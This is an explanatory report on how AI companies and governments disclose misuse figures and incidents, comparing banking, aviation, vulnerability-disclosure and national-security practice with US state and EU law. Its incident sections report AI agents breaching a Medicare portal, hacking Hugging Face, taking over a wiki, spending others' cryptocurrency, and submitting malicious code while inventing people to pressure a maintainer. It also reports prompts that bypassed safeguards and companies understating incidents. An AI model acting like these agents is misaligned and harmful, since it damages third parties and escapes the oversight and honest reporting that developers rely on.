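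FinCEN's 2010 rule distinguishes statistical or general information, which may indicate that a bank has filed reports, from information that could alert the person concerned. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. FinCEN also publishes downloadable figures by industry, with rankings by state and type of activity.

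Some FinCEN publications cover a single crime. In August 2026 it analysed 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 that banks and other firms had linked to suspected human smuggling. Around 97% came from money services businesses, which include money-transfer firms. The number of reports fell by 62% in 2025. As with flags, the fall could reflect less smuggling or less detection, and the total doesn't show which.

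FinCEN's national totals probably give criminals little help in choosing a bank, because they combine many institutions. About 335,000 institutions and other filers send FinCEN reports of various kinds. The ten largest filers submitted about 45% of suspicious-activity reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), but a national total for smuggling still doesn't show which firm is lax. AI companies publish their own figures, so a low number points directly to one company's monitoring. A central body could publish combined totals for the industry, but because there are only a few large AI companies, these would hide less about each company than the bank totals do. Combined totals would also prevent parents from comparing the companies.

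FinCEN's totals don't measure recall, since nobody knows how much money laundering the banks miss. But its 2025 review gives a related figure, the share of active FBI investigations linked to suspicious-activity reports or to the routine reports that banks file on large cash transactions. That share was 47.6% in the organised crime and drugs programme, 38.8% for complex financial crime and 15.1% for international terrorism.

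These figures don't measure recall, because some investigations may have started with a report, the cash reports don't depend on suspicion, and the figures cover only people the FBI already knows about. The figure for terrorism may also be low because terrorists leave fewer traces at banks. Still, the figures compare the reports with cases that investigators often learned about in other ways, and the US government publishes them by type of crime despite the low figure for terrorism.

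Police forces and AI companies could produce something similar. When police find that a violent offender used a chatbot, they could ask whether the company had flagged the account beforehand and whether it had told anyone. Tumbler Ridge would count as a case that OpenAI flagged but didn't refer to police. Few such cases would occur in a year, so the published share of offenders flagged beforehand would have to combine several years and companies to avoid identifying anyone. It would show the public how often monitoring had noticed people who went on to do serious harm, without showing misusers how much misuse monitoring catches at any one company or for any one type of request.

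## How much of an incident should be made public, and when?

A company can hide a small count by merging it with others, but it can't do that with an account of a single incident. Readers want the date, the place, the target and the method, but any of these can identify a victim or user, or show an attacker an unfixed weakness. In the second half of 2026, companies and governments disclosed many such incidents, some within days and others only after months.

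### What one account can give away

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they don't show how common misuse is. The report identifies most victims by type, such as "an airline" or "an energy company".

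A victim's type can still be quite specific. Hackers got into systems holding tens of millions of the airline's passenger records, and those who attacked the energy company said they could control car chargers in customers' homes. Few firms fit either description. In a third case, thieves posted a technology company's data on a public website to extort money, so anyone who saw the site can probably name the company. Anthropic also pointed out that Microsoft had described in July how one group attacked hotel guests over Wi-Fi. A reader of both reports may learn more than either company meant to reveal, as in the earlier example of the engineer's salary.

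Suspects' identities are just as hard to hide. Anthropic didn't name two students whom it accused of hacking, but it gave their province, their school within the university, a company where one of them had interned and a second company where that student was interviewing for a job. The interviewer could probably identify the student. Many readers will think this is fair because the espionage operation targeted about fifty organisations, but if Anthropic was wrong about a student, the same details would point to an innocent person.

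The biology cases are more delicate because Anthropic didn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents. But the same article describes a grant application from May for gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new or stronger abilities. It names the virus, chikungunya, and mentions that a military institute was to do the work. Those details may be enough for specialists in the field to suspect a particular colleague.

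Describing the method carries a different risk. Anthropic didn't name the security product in which the students' group had found several unknown flaws. It did say that another attacker had used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites. Naming WordPress warns website owners, but it also shows other attackers where to look if the flaw is still open.

### How late the disclosures came

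| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation found it | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack real people during a UK test | 25–28 July | 28 July | Early August | The institute running the test |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI model spends someone else's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | Mid-October | OpenAI |
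| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From mid-May | Some weeks before it became public | 4 September | Outside researchers |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, made the quickest disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run 122 times with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst attempt, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

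AISI stopped the test within about an hour of the alert. Before publishing, it told GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI didn't name the project. It didn't publish its study of why the model had attacked and what broader lessons followed until 23 October. If AISI had waited for this study before saying anything, the public would have heard about the incident nearly three months late.

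OpenAI keeps a public page of cases in which its agents misbehaved. It set the page up after July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on the page by 16 October. The earliest dated from January and most from May or June, but OpenAI often took months to discover or disclose them. The four most recently added cases all happened in June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September.

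(AISI's report also has a count of 19, but of individual actions, which AISI says were not separate incidents. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from an OpenAI model.)

OpenAI left some details out of its cases. In one, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI didn't name the website, but people who work with health statistics may be able to guess it. In the cryptocurrency case, the exact date could help someone find the wallet, since most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every payment and its time.

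OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers until researchers made the case public. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after they published their findings. Anyone who kept a copy of the traces that AISI and GitHub removed could publish those too. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as explaining that it had not shared the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That might justify a shorter account, but it is a poor reason for publishing nothing, because readers need to know how often something happens as well as that it can happen. OpenAI then promised rules for disclosing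 such cases and published the first six reports under them on 17 September.

### The Medicare breach

The best record of a delay is nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government website for Medicare statistics early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

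The agency first looked at the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September and criticised OpenAI for taking so long and for writing to a general mailbox. At that point there was no evidence that the agent had seen personal information.

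OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" by emailing the address that members of the public use to report security flaws. That address would have been right for a researcher who had noticed a weakness, but OpenAI's agent had already used the weakness. A message to a senior official that began with that fact would probably have been handled faster.

The Australian government also wanted to control the timing, and its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. In November the government published the 18 recommendations of a review into the incident and accepted them in full, but it held back the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has since published a fuller version on its website, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for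 an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which includes an account of the incident.

### The dispute over technical indicators

An organisation that reads about an attack can check whether the same attackers have been in its own network by searching its records for indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses, domain names and files the attackers used. The Reuters journalist Sriram noted that Anthropic's August 2025 threat report contained no technical indicators "such as IPs or prompts". Security researchers complained about the same omission that November, when Anthropic described a Chinese espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Without indicators, outsiders could not look for the attackers or verify Anthropic's account.

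According to a summary by Particle News, Anthropic instead shared indicators privately with partners and authorities in August 2025. This approach has some merit, because attackers who see their addresses in a public report will stop using them, and defenders then lose a way to track the attackers. But a small hospital or local newspaper is unlikely to be among the partners who receive the indicators.

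The September 2026 report largely changed this. For several operations, Anthropic published domain names, internet addresses, Telegram group numbers or the names of malicious apps. Some were already old. One address in a dating-app fraud case was marked "observed April 2026", five months before publication. Attackers may have abandoned such an address long before the report came out, and its next user could be innocent. Old indicators are still useful for searching old records, if an organisation has kept those records.

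Indicators may also be less useful than they used to be. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt the malware when it was detected, so a list of the group's files would help only until the next rebuild.

Reuters mentioned prompts together with internet addresses, but a prompt that got past Claude's safeguards could work for anyone who copied it, whereas an address mostly helps people who are looking for the attacker. The argument for withholding such prompts is much the same as the one for withholding detection rates. Even so, Anthropic was less strict in September than in its August pilot, where it withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. In the September report, it explained in general terms how Chinese AI companies got Claude to reveal hidden reasoning, and said it was still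 introducing defences. Perhaps Anthropic thought that everyone with the means to use the method already knew it.

### How aviation removes identifying details

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and near misses, including their own. NASA neither employs nor regulates them, which makes it easier for them to be honest.

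NASA's aviation reporting form has a strip for the person's name and contact details. At least two analysts read each report, and they can call the person to ask questions. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the aviation authorities without naming the source. It then returns the date-stamped strip as proof that the person reported, and keeps no copy of the name. Before a report goes into the public database, analysts remove the names of people and airlines and make other details vaguer. The database gives the month but not the day, the time only as a six-hour block, and often the code ZZZ in place of the airport.

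People also have a selfish reason to report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, is not allowed to use these reports to punish them. If someone broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days, the agency normally waives the penalty, with some conditions. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

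Removing names works well in aviation because a near miss reported at "ZZZ" could have happened at any of hundreds of airports. There are only a few large AI developers, so Australian officials would have recognised the Medicare case immediately even if it had appeared as "a developer's agent breached a health agency's website". It would also be odd to give a company with billions in revenue the protection that persuades pilots to admit mistakes. The system might suit the company's engineers better, because they could tell an outside body about a near miss that their employer would rather keep quiet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes near misses in its definition of an incident.

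METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* already includes two cases that companies shared anonymously. But METR also says that public accounts of incidents often contain so little information that it is hard to judge how serious they were, and removing more details would make this harder. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests a solution, with one list of what every report should include and another of what companies should keep and give to investigators on request.

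### How software researchers set a deadline

Someone who finds a flaw in a program faces the same choice as a company with an incident. If they publish at once, attackers can use the flaw before anyone has fixed it. If they tell only the software's maker, the maker may do nothing for years. Most researchers now use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately, set a deadline for the fix, and publish when the deadline passes, whether or not the fix is ready.

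The CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for software flaws, normally gives a software maker 45 days to fix a flaw before making it public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw within that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give people time to install the update. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero gives the maker only 7 days to fix it.

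In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw to a company, it publicly names the company, the affected product and the date the deadline ends, but says nothing about the flaw itself. Everyone can then see that the company has a problem to fix and how long it is taking, while attackers learn very little. AI companies could do the same with incidents.

Under a 90-day rule, the deadline for the Medicare flaw would have been 9 December, 90 days after OpenAI's email. The Australian government needed only 14 days. But the rule wouldn't have made OpenAI send the email sooner, because the 90 days start when the finder tells the owner, and OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach. A rule for AI incidents would therefore also need a deadline for the company to tell whoever was affected, counted from when it learns of the incident. Several governments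 have or are considering legal deadlines of this kind, though mostly for reports to the authorities.

Some AI incidents also have no fix to wait for. Services Australia could repair the flaw in its website, but nobody can release an update that stops models from cheating on hard tasks. A company that says it will publish once it has solved that problem may never have to publish.

### Who gains from waiting?

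Victims often need to hear about an incident before the public does. If OpenAI had published its account on 10 September, attackers could have read about the hole in the Medicare website before the agency had opened its email. AISI waited a week or so before publishing, which gave it time to warn people the agent had contacted.

Early accounts are also likely to be wrong. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies later admitted that their incidents had gone further than they first reported. A company that publishes quickly has to be willing to correct its account, and readers shouldn't treat every correction as proof of a cover-up.

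But waiting can harm other victims, who don't know to check whether they were affected. When the Medicare breach became public, Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that it might also have affected three other government systems. Until then, the owners of those systems had no reason to check their records from June, and many organisations delete such records after a few months.

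Waiting also protects the company's reputation. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, unnamed sources, rather than OpenAI, revealed that the company hadn't noticed the Hugging Face attack until well after others had contained it. After that attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them later said OpenAI had refused to answer. The wiki case became public soon afterwards.

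Asking what the company is waiting for can help tell the two kinds of delay apart. A repair, a warning to the people affected or a police operation will end at some point, and an outsider can check that it has. A company that says "we had already shared similar cases" or "we are still investigating" gives no end date. It could instead publish a short notice with the kind of incident and the reason for the delay, add the details once that reason no longer applies, and explain the causes when it understands them. AISI did roughly this, though it had an advantage over OpenAI because it caught its agents while the incident was happening.

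### One timeline, published three ways

How precise should the dates be? Suppose OpenAI had described the Medicare case as a breach of "a government health statistics site", without naming Australia.

| Event | Exact date | Month | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaches the site | 19 June | June | April–June |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach | 12 August | August | July–September |
| OpenAI tells the owner | 10 September | September | July–September |
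| The breach becomes public | 24 September | September | July–September |

Exact dates make the site easier to identify. If the owner had taken it offline for repairs on 15 September, any regular user who read the timeline could have recognized the site. If the timeline gave only the month, several sites might fit, and probably many more if it gave only the quarter.

(Exact dates can also confuse people. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page gives 18 June for the breach, presumably because it was still the day before in California. A reader could mistake this for a second incident.)

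The vaguer dates also hide how long everyone waited. The next table shows what a reader could work out about each delay, in days.

| Delay | Exact dates | Months only | Quarters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 54 | 32 to 91 | 1 to 182 |
| From then until it told the owner | 29 | 1 to 60 | 0 to 91 |
| From then until the public knew | 14 | 0 to 29 | 0 to 91 |

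The first delay shows how well OpenAI monitored its agents, and the second shows how quickly it acted on what it knew. If the timeline gave only quarters, readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI told the owner on the same day or three months later, so they would no longer see what Albanese complained about.

OpenAI could instead give the quarter of the breach and the exact length of each delay, but readers could still work out the date of the breach. The date of Albanese's press conference, 24 September, was public. Anyone who linked it to the case could count back through the successive delays of 14, 29 and 54 days to 19 June.

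Rounding each delay to whole weeks works better. The timeline would then give delays of 8, 4 and 2 weeks. Each could be off by up to 3 days either way, so someone who counted back from the press conference would know only that the breach happened between 9 and 27 June. That hides the date nearly as well as giving only the month, and readers can still see that OpenAI knew about the breach for around four weeks before telling the agency.

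## What does the law require to be published, and what may be withheld?

No US state law on advanced AI requires a company to publish how many accounts it banned or how many requests its models refused. Companies instead report their most serious incidents to a state office, which keeps the reports confidential and gives lawmakers a combined summary. California also requires a yearly count from companion chatbot operators. European law requires more figures, but only for some parts of a service like Claude.

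### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, each time they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. Neither document has to include misuse statistics.

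Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The form asks for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model, so a report need not identify any user. Companies and members of the public submit reports through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request.

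From January 2027 the office must also produce a yearly summary with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the public won't learn which models were involved. Under an earlier version of the law, the attorney general would have published the summary, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law only tells the office to send it to the Legislature and the governor. The public will probably see it anyway, because the exemption from records requests covers the individual reports and doesn't mention the summary.

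The summary may contain very few incidents, because the law counts only four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
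- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

Only the last kind can occur without harming anyone. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The first yearly summary could therefore leave out one of the best-known AI incidents of the year, and a reader who saw a zero might think nothing had gone wrong.

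OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law after the attack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

California has also sued OpenAI over the attack under state unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before. If the attack had met the threshold, OpenAI's report to the state would have been confidential, but the complaint is public.

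### What companies may black out

A developer may redact the documents it must publish under SB 53 if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Users' privacy isn't on the list, so a company would have to rely on a privacy law to remove a detail about a user. It could probably cite public safety to remove a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

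The duty to explain redactions helps readers only if the company publishes the document. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI may have broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including assessments of loss of control. Outsiders can notice a missing document only by comparing what a company published with what it had promised.

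SB 53 may also apply to some figures that companies publish voluntarily, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a large developer invented a detection rate for requests about biological weapons, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A mistaken figure published in good faith and with reasonable grounds would not break this rule.

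### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law closely but have shorter deadlines. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A state office for AI developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
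| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First yearly summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Public list of large developers | Not required | Required | Required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

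The 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* section of the RAISE Act. New York's summary goes to the governor and legislative leaders. The individual reports are exempt from records requests in both states, and New York's exemption still applies after the office passes a report to another agency. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows that New York copied California's list of permitted redactions. Illinois copied it too. IRMI's *NY RAISE Act Critical Safety Incident Reporting* gives the New York fines and notes that private citizens cannot sue under the law over violations.

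None of the three reporting rules requires a company to tell the victim. If a breach like the Medicare one happened in New York and met the reporting threshold, a company could inform the state within 72 hours and still not tell the owner of the hacked website for weeks.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can read unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a short summary.

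Even state officials have a right only to a redacted copy, and if they hold a full one, the law bars them from releasing it. The audit checks whether the company follows its own framework and publishes the required documents. It doesn't directly cover the law's separate section on incident reporting, so an auditor could approve a company that had failed to report an incident.

### Can a combined total hide one company?

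Combining reports protects people well when the total covers thousands of them, but it may protect companies less here, since the total might cover two incidents at two companies. The public will know which companies could have reported, because the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* section requires the state to publish a list of large developers, and Illinois must do the same.

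Suppose six companies are on New York's list and the summary for 2027 covers two incidents, both involving models that deceived their developers. The table shows what each company can work out by subtracting its own reports from the total.

| Incidents the company reported itself | What it learns about its rivals |
|---|---|
| 2 | None of them reported anything |
| 1 | They reported one between them |
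| 0 | They reported two between them |

Staff move between these companies and talk to each other, so a company that knows one of five rivals had an incident may soon guess which one. Guessing is even easier if the summary also includes the fact that the incident involved internal use of a coding agent.

A member of the public has less information to subtract from the summary but can compare it with news reports. An incident that killed or injured people would probably be in the news already, so removing the company's name would hide little. Readers could then connect any new detail in the summary to that company, as in the case of the Brazilian farmer. Anonymity matters most for the deception cases, which can happen inside a company without outsiders noticing.

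The usual protections don't work on numbers this small. With a minimum cell size of 11, the state would probably have to withhold the total every year. Added noise would have to cover all of a company's reports to hide whether it reported anything. If the state assumed at most two reports per company and chose ε = 1, 95% of errors would be within about 6, so a published figure of 2 would be meaningless.

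Combining several years into one total protects companies a little, but another state's figures can reveal the count for each year. A company will often have to report the same incident in all three states, because their definitions are so similar. If Illinois publishes only a combined total of 3 for 2027 and 2028, and New York publishes a 1 for 2027, readers can infer that there were 2 in 2028.

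Other rules make the subtraction less reliable. Members of the public can also report incidents. If the state combines the public reports it reviews with the companies' reports in one total, a company can work out only the maximum number its rivals could have reported. California may also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require them to send the state anything. The state's total could then fall because companies had started reporting to the federal government. New York avoids this gap by requiring copies of the federal reports.

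The laws don't specify whose identity "anonymized" is meant to protect. A bare total already protects users and victims, but no state can promise the same protection to a company when there are only six. Arguably, states should name the company after a fixed delay that gives it time to fix the problem, and keep only victims and users anonymous. The drawback is that companies might respond by interpreting "materially increased catastrophic risk" more narrowly and reporting fewer incidents, which a state can't easily discover on its own. As written, though, the laws seem to rule out naming companies in the yearly summaries, even after a delay.

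### Counting crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is the only one of these state laws that requires a public count of events in ordinary chats. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer them to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made in the previous calendar year, and the office must post the data online.

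An earlier version of the bill would have counted how often a company detected suicidal thoughts and how often its chatbot brought up suicide, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It would also have required regular independent audits. The final version counts only what users can already see, and it leaves out how often chatbots brought up suicide, which is probably the figure many parents would want most.

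A high number of referrals could mean that many users were in distress, or that the chatbot shows a hotline number whenever anyone mentions feeling sad. The law doesn't specify whether companies should count only users in California, so one company might report a state figure and another a worldwide one.

SB 243 forbids any identifiers or personal information in the report, which may include only the count of referrals and a description of the company's procedures. This rules out a breakdown by age or county, which could produce very small counts. But the law sets no minimum for the count or for the size of the company. Suppose a start-up runs a companion chatbot for the 300 students at one college and makes a single referral in a year. The state would have to post that count, and students who knew that a classmate had been struggling might guess who had been referred.

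The rules around the count are still changing. In September 2026 California passed further laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

### Europe's standard forms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services, except those run by small firms, to publish a content moderation report at least once a year. Each report must include the number of orders from public authorities by country and type of illegal content, the service's own moderation decisions by type and detection method, and the number of user complaints. It must also give the accuracy and possible error rate of the service's automated tools, which US state laws don't require. Since July 2025, companies have had to collect these figures in standard templates so that readers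 can compare services.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), published in February, covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. Anthropic filled in the templates as far as it could but said their format "is not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". The law mainly concerns services that store or spread what users post. A social network can count each post it deletes as a moderation decision, but there is nothing to delete when a chatbot refuses to write something.

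Anthropic's overview mentions blocking web addresses in search results and taking action against accounts. It separately describes training Claude to avoid harmful answers, as a protection that also applies to features the law doesn't cover. The templates therefore probably leave out most refusals.

The eight months in this report overlap with two of Anthropic's voluntary half-yearly reports. If both series counted the same bans, a reader could subtract the July to December figure from the eight-month total to get the number for May and June. This doesn't work because the voluntary figures are worldwide and cover more of Anthropic's services. A company that made its reports consistent, as readers would like, would have to check what could be learned by subtracting one figure from another.

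The law's list of required figures also makes no exception for small counts. If a company received only one order about terrorist content from a Maltese court in a year, it would have to publish a count of 1 for Malta, and anyone who had followed the case could recognise it.

Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break down the accuracy of their automated tools by official language. Like figures on recall by language, this breakdown can show misusers which language to switch to. These services may leave details out of their published risk assessments and audit reports if the details would create security weaknesses or harm users, but that permission doesn't cover the language breakdown.

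### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate incident rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident to the national authority where it happened, normally within 15 days, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Few such reports are likely before then.

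Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
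| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code's second category doesn't require deaths or billion-dollar losses, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might qualify in Europe even though it didn't in California. It is less clear whether the duty covers unreleased experimental models.

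The public sees little of this. Officials must keep the information confidential, and the Act has no clear equivalent of the yearly summaries in the three US states, so Europeans may have to rely on an American summary to learn how many serious incidents happened in a year. Under the code, companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where needed to assess or reduce serious risks, but they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

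### Why national-security demands appear only as ranges

By contrast, the US government limits what companies may publish about government requests for data. The FBI can demand customer records with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval, and a special court can order a company to hand over messages or other data under foreign-intelligence law. These demands usually come with a secrecy order. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 lets a company under such an order use one of four formats to report the number of demands and the number of accounts or other identifiers targeted.

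| Width of range | Lowest range | How often | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0–999 | Twice a year | Separate figures for several kinds of demand |
| 500 | 0–499 | Twice a year | Separate figures for fewer kinds |
| 250 | 0–249 | Twice a year | All kinds combined |
| 100 | 0–99 | Once a year, after a year's delay | All kinds combined |

A company has to choose one format, which prevents a simple form of differencing. If it could report the same period as both 250–499 and 200–299, readers would know the number was between 250 and 299.

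The lowest range always includes zero, so a suspected spy who uses a small chatbot can't tell from the report whether the government has ever asked the company for anything. In the two more detailed formats, a company must also wait 540 days before including the first court order for a new service. Otherwise, targets could learn from the figures that the government had started collecting data from a service they believed was safe.

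The ranges also hide a lot from everyone else. If demands to a company rise from 12 to 90 in a year, it reports 0–99 both times, hiding a more than sevenfold increase. If they rise from 98 to 101, the reported range changes from 0–99 to 100–199, which makes the increase look much larger than it was. Most AI companies are probably in the lowest range, where the public can learn almost nothing from the figures.

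A company that has never received a demand has no secrecy order to obey, so it can say that it has received none. Some companies include this statement, called a warrant canary, in every report, and readers take its disappearance as a sign that a demand has arrived. A new row for radiological weapons in a ban table also reveals something through a change between reports, but with a canary the company intends readers to notice the change. US courts don't seem to have settled whether the government can force a company to keep repeating the statement after it has become false.

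In 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report with exact figures for the second half of 2013. The FBI refused to let it publish the figures, and Twitter sued. In Twitter v. Garland (2023), a federal appeals court ruled for the government. Because the restriction limited speech based on its content, the judges applied the strictest constitutional test, which requires a compelling reason and a narrow restriction. After reading classified evidence, they concluded that exact figures could help foreign adversaries work out where the government was and wasn't watching. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

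The government's argument for secrecy closely resembles the case for keeping an AI company's flag counts secret, because even a total without names can show people which service to avoid. But the government had to defend its secrecy before judges who could read the evidence. An AI company can withhold its detection rates without convincing anyone, and SB 53 requires it to give a reason only when it redacts a document the law makes it publish.

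## Can outsiders check the figures without reading the chats?

Protections that hide users also make mistakes harder to notice. If the rows of an exact table don't add up to its total, readers know that something is wrong. Rounded or noisy rows often don't add up anyway, so readers can't tell whether a mismatch comes from an error or from the protection. A withheld cell could also hide a number that the company miscounted.

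A company can also use the noise to get a flattering result. Suppose it adds noise with ε = 1 to its count of serious incidents, but secretly draws the noise twenty times and publishes the lowest result. The published count will typically be almost 3 too low, which is well within the error the company has announced.

Some figures have a second source. For example, NCMEC knows how many child-safety reports each company sent. But only the company can count its bans, flags and refusals, so outsiders need another way to check these.

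| Method | Who reads chats | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential audit | An auditor, who reads a sample | Few labels in the sample are wrong |
| Access for vetted researchers | Researchers, if the data include chats | An independent estimate agrees with the company's |
| Sealed hardware | Nobody, only software | A known program produced the figure |
| Cryptographic proof | Nobody outside the company | The total matches records the company can no longer change |

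All four methods start from records that the company supplies, and none can prove that those records are complete. An auditor or researcher who reads some chats can estimate how often the classifier mislabels them, but hardware and proofs can't reveal this.

### A recount under confidentiality

In a confidential audit, the company first locks its list of chats for the period so it can't remove any later. The auditor picks a random sample from the list. Two reviewers then read each sampled chat on the company's premises, with names removed and the classifier's label hidden, and decide whether it was misuse. The auditor publishes only how often the reviewers disagreed with the classifier.

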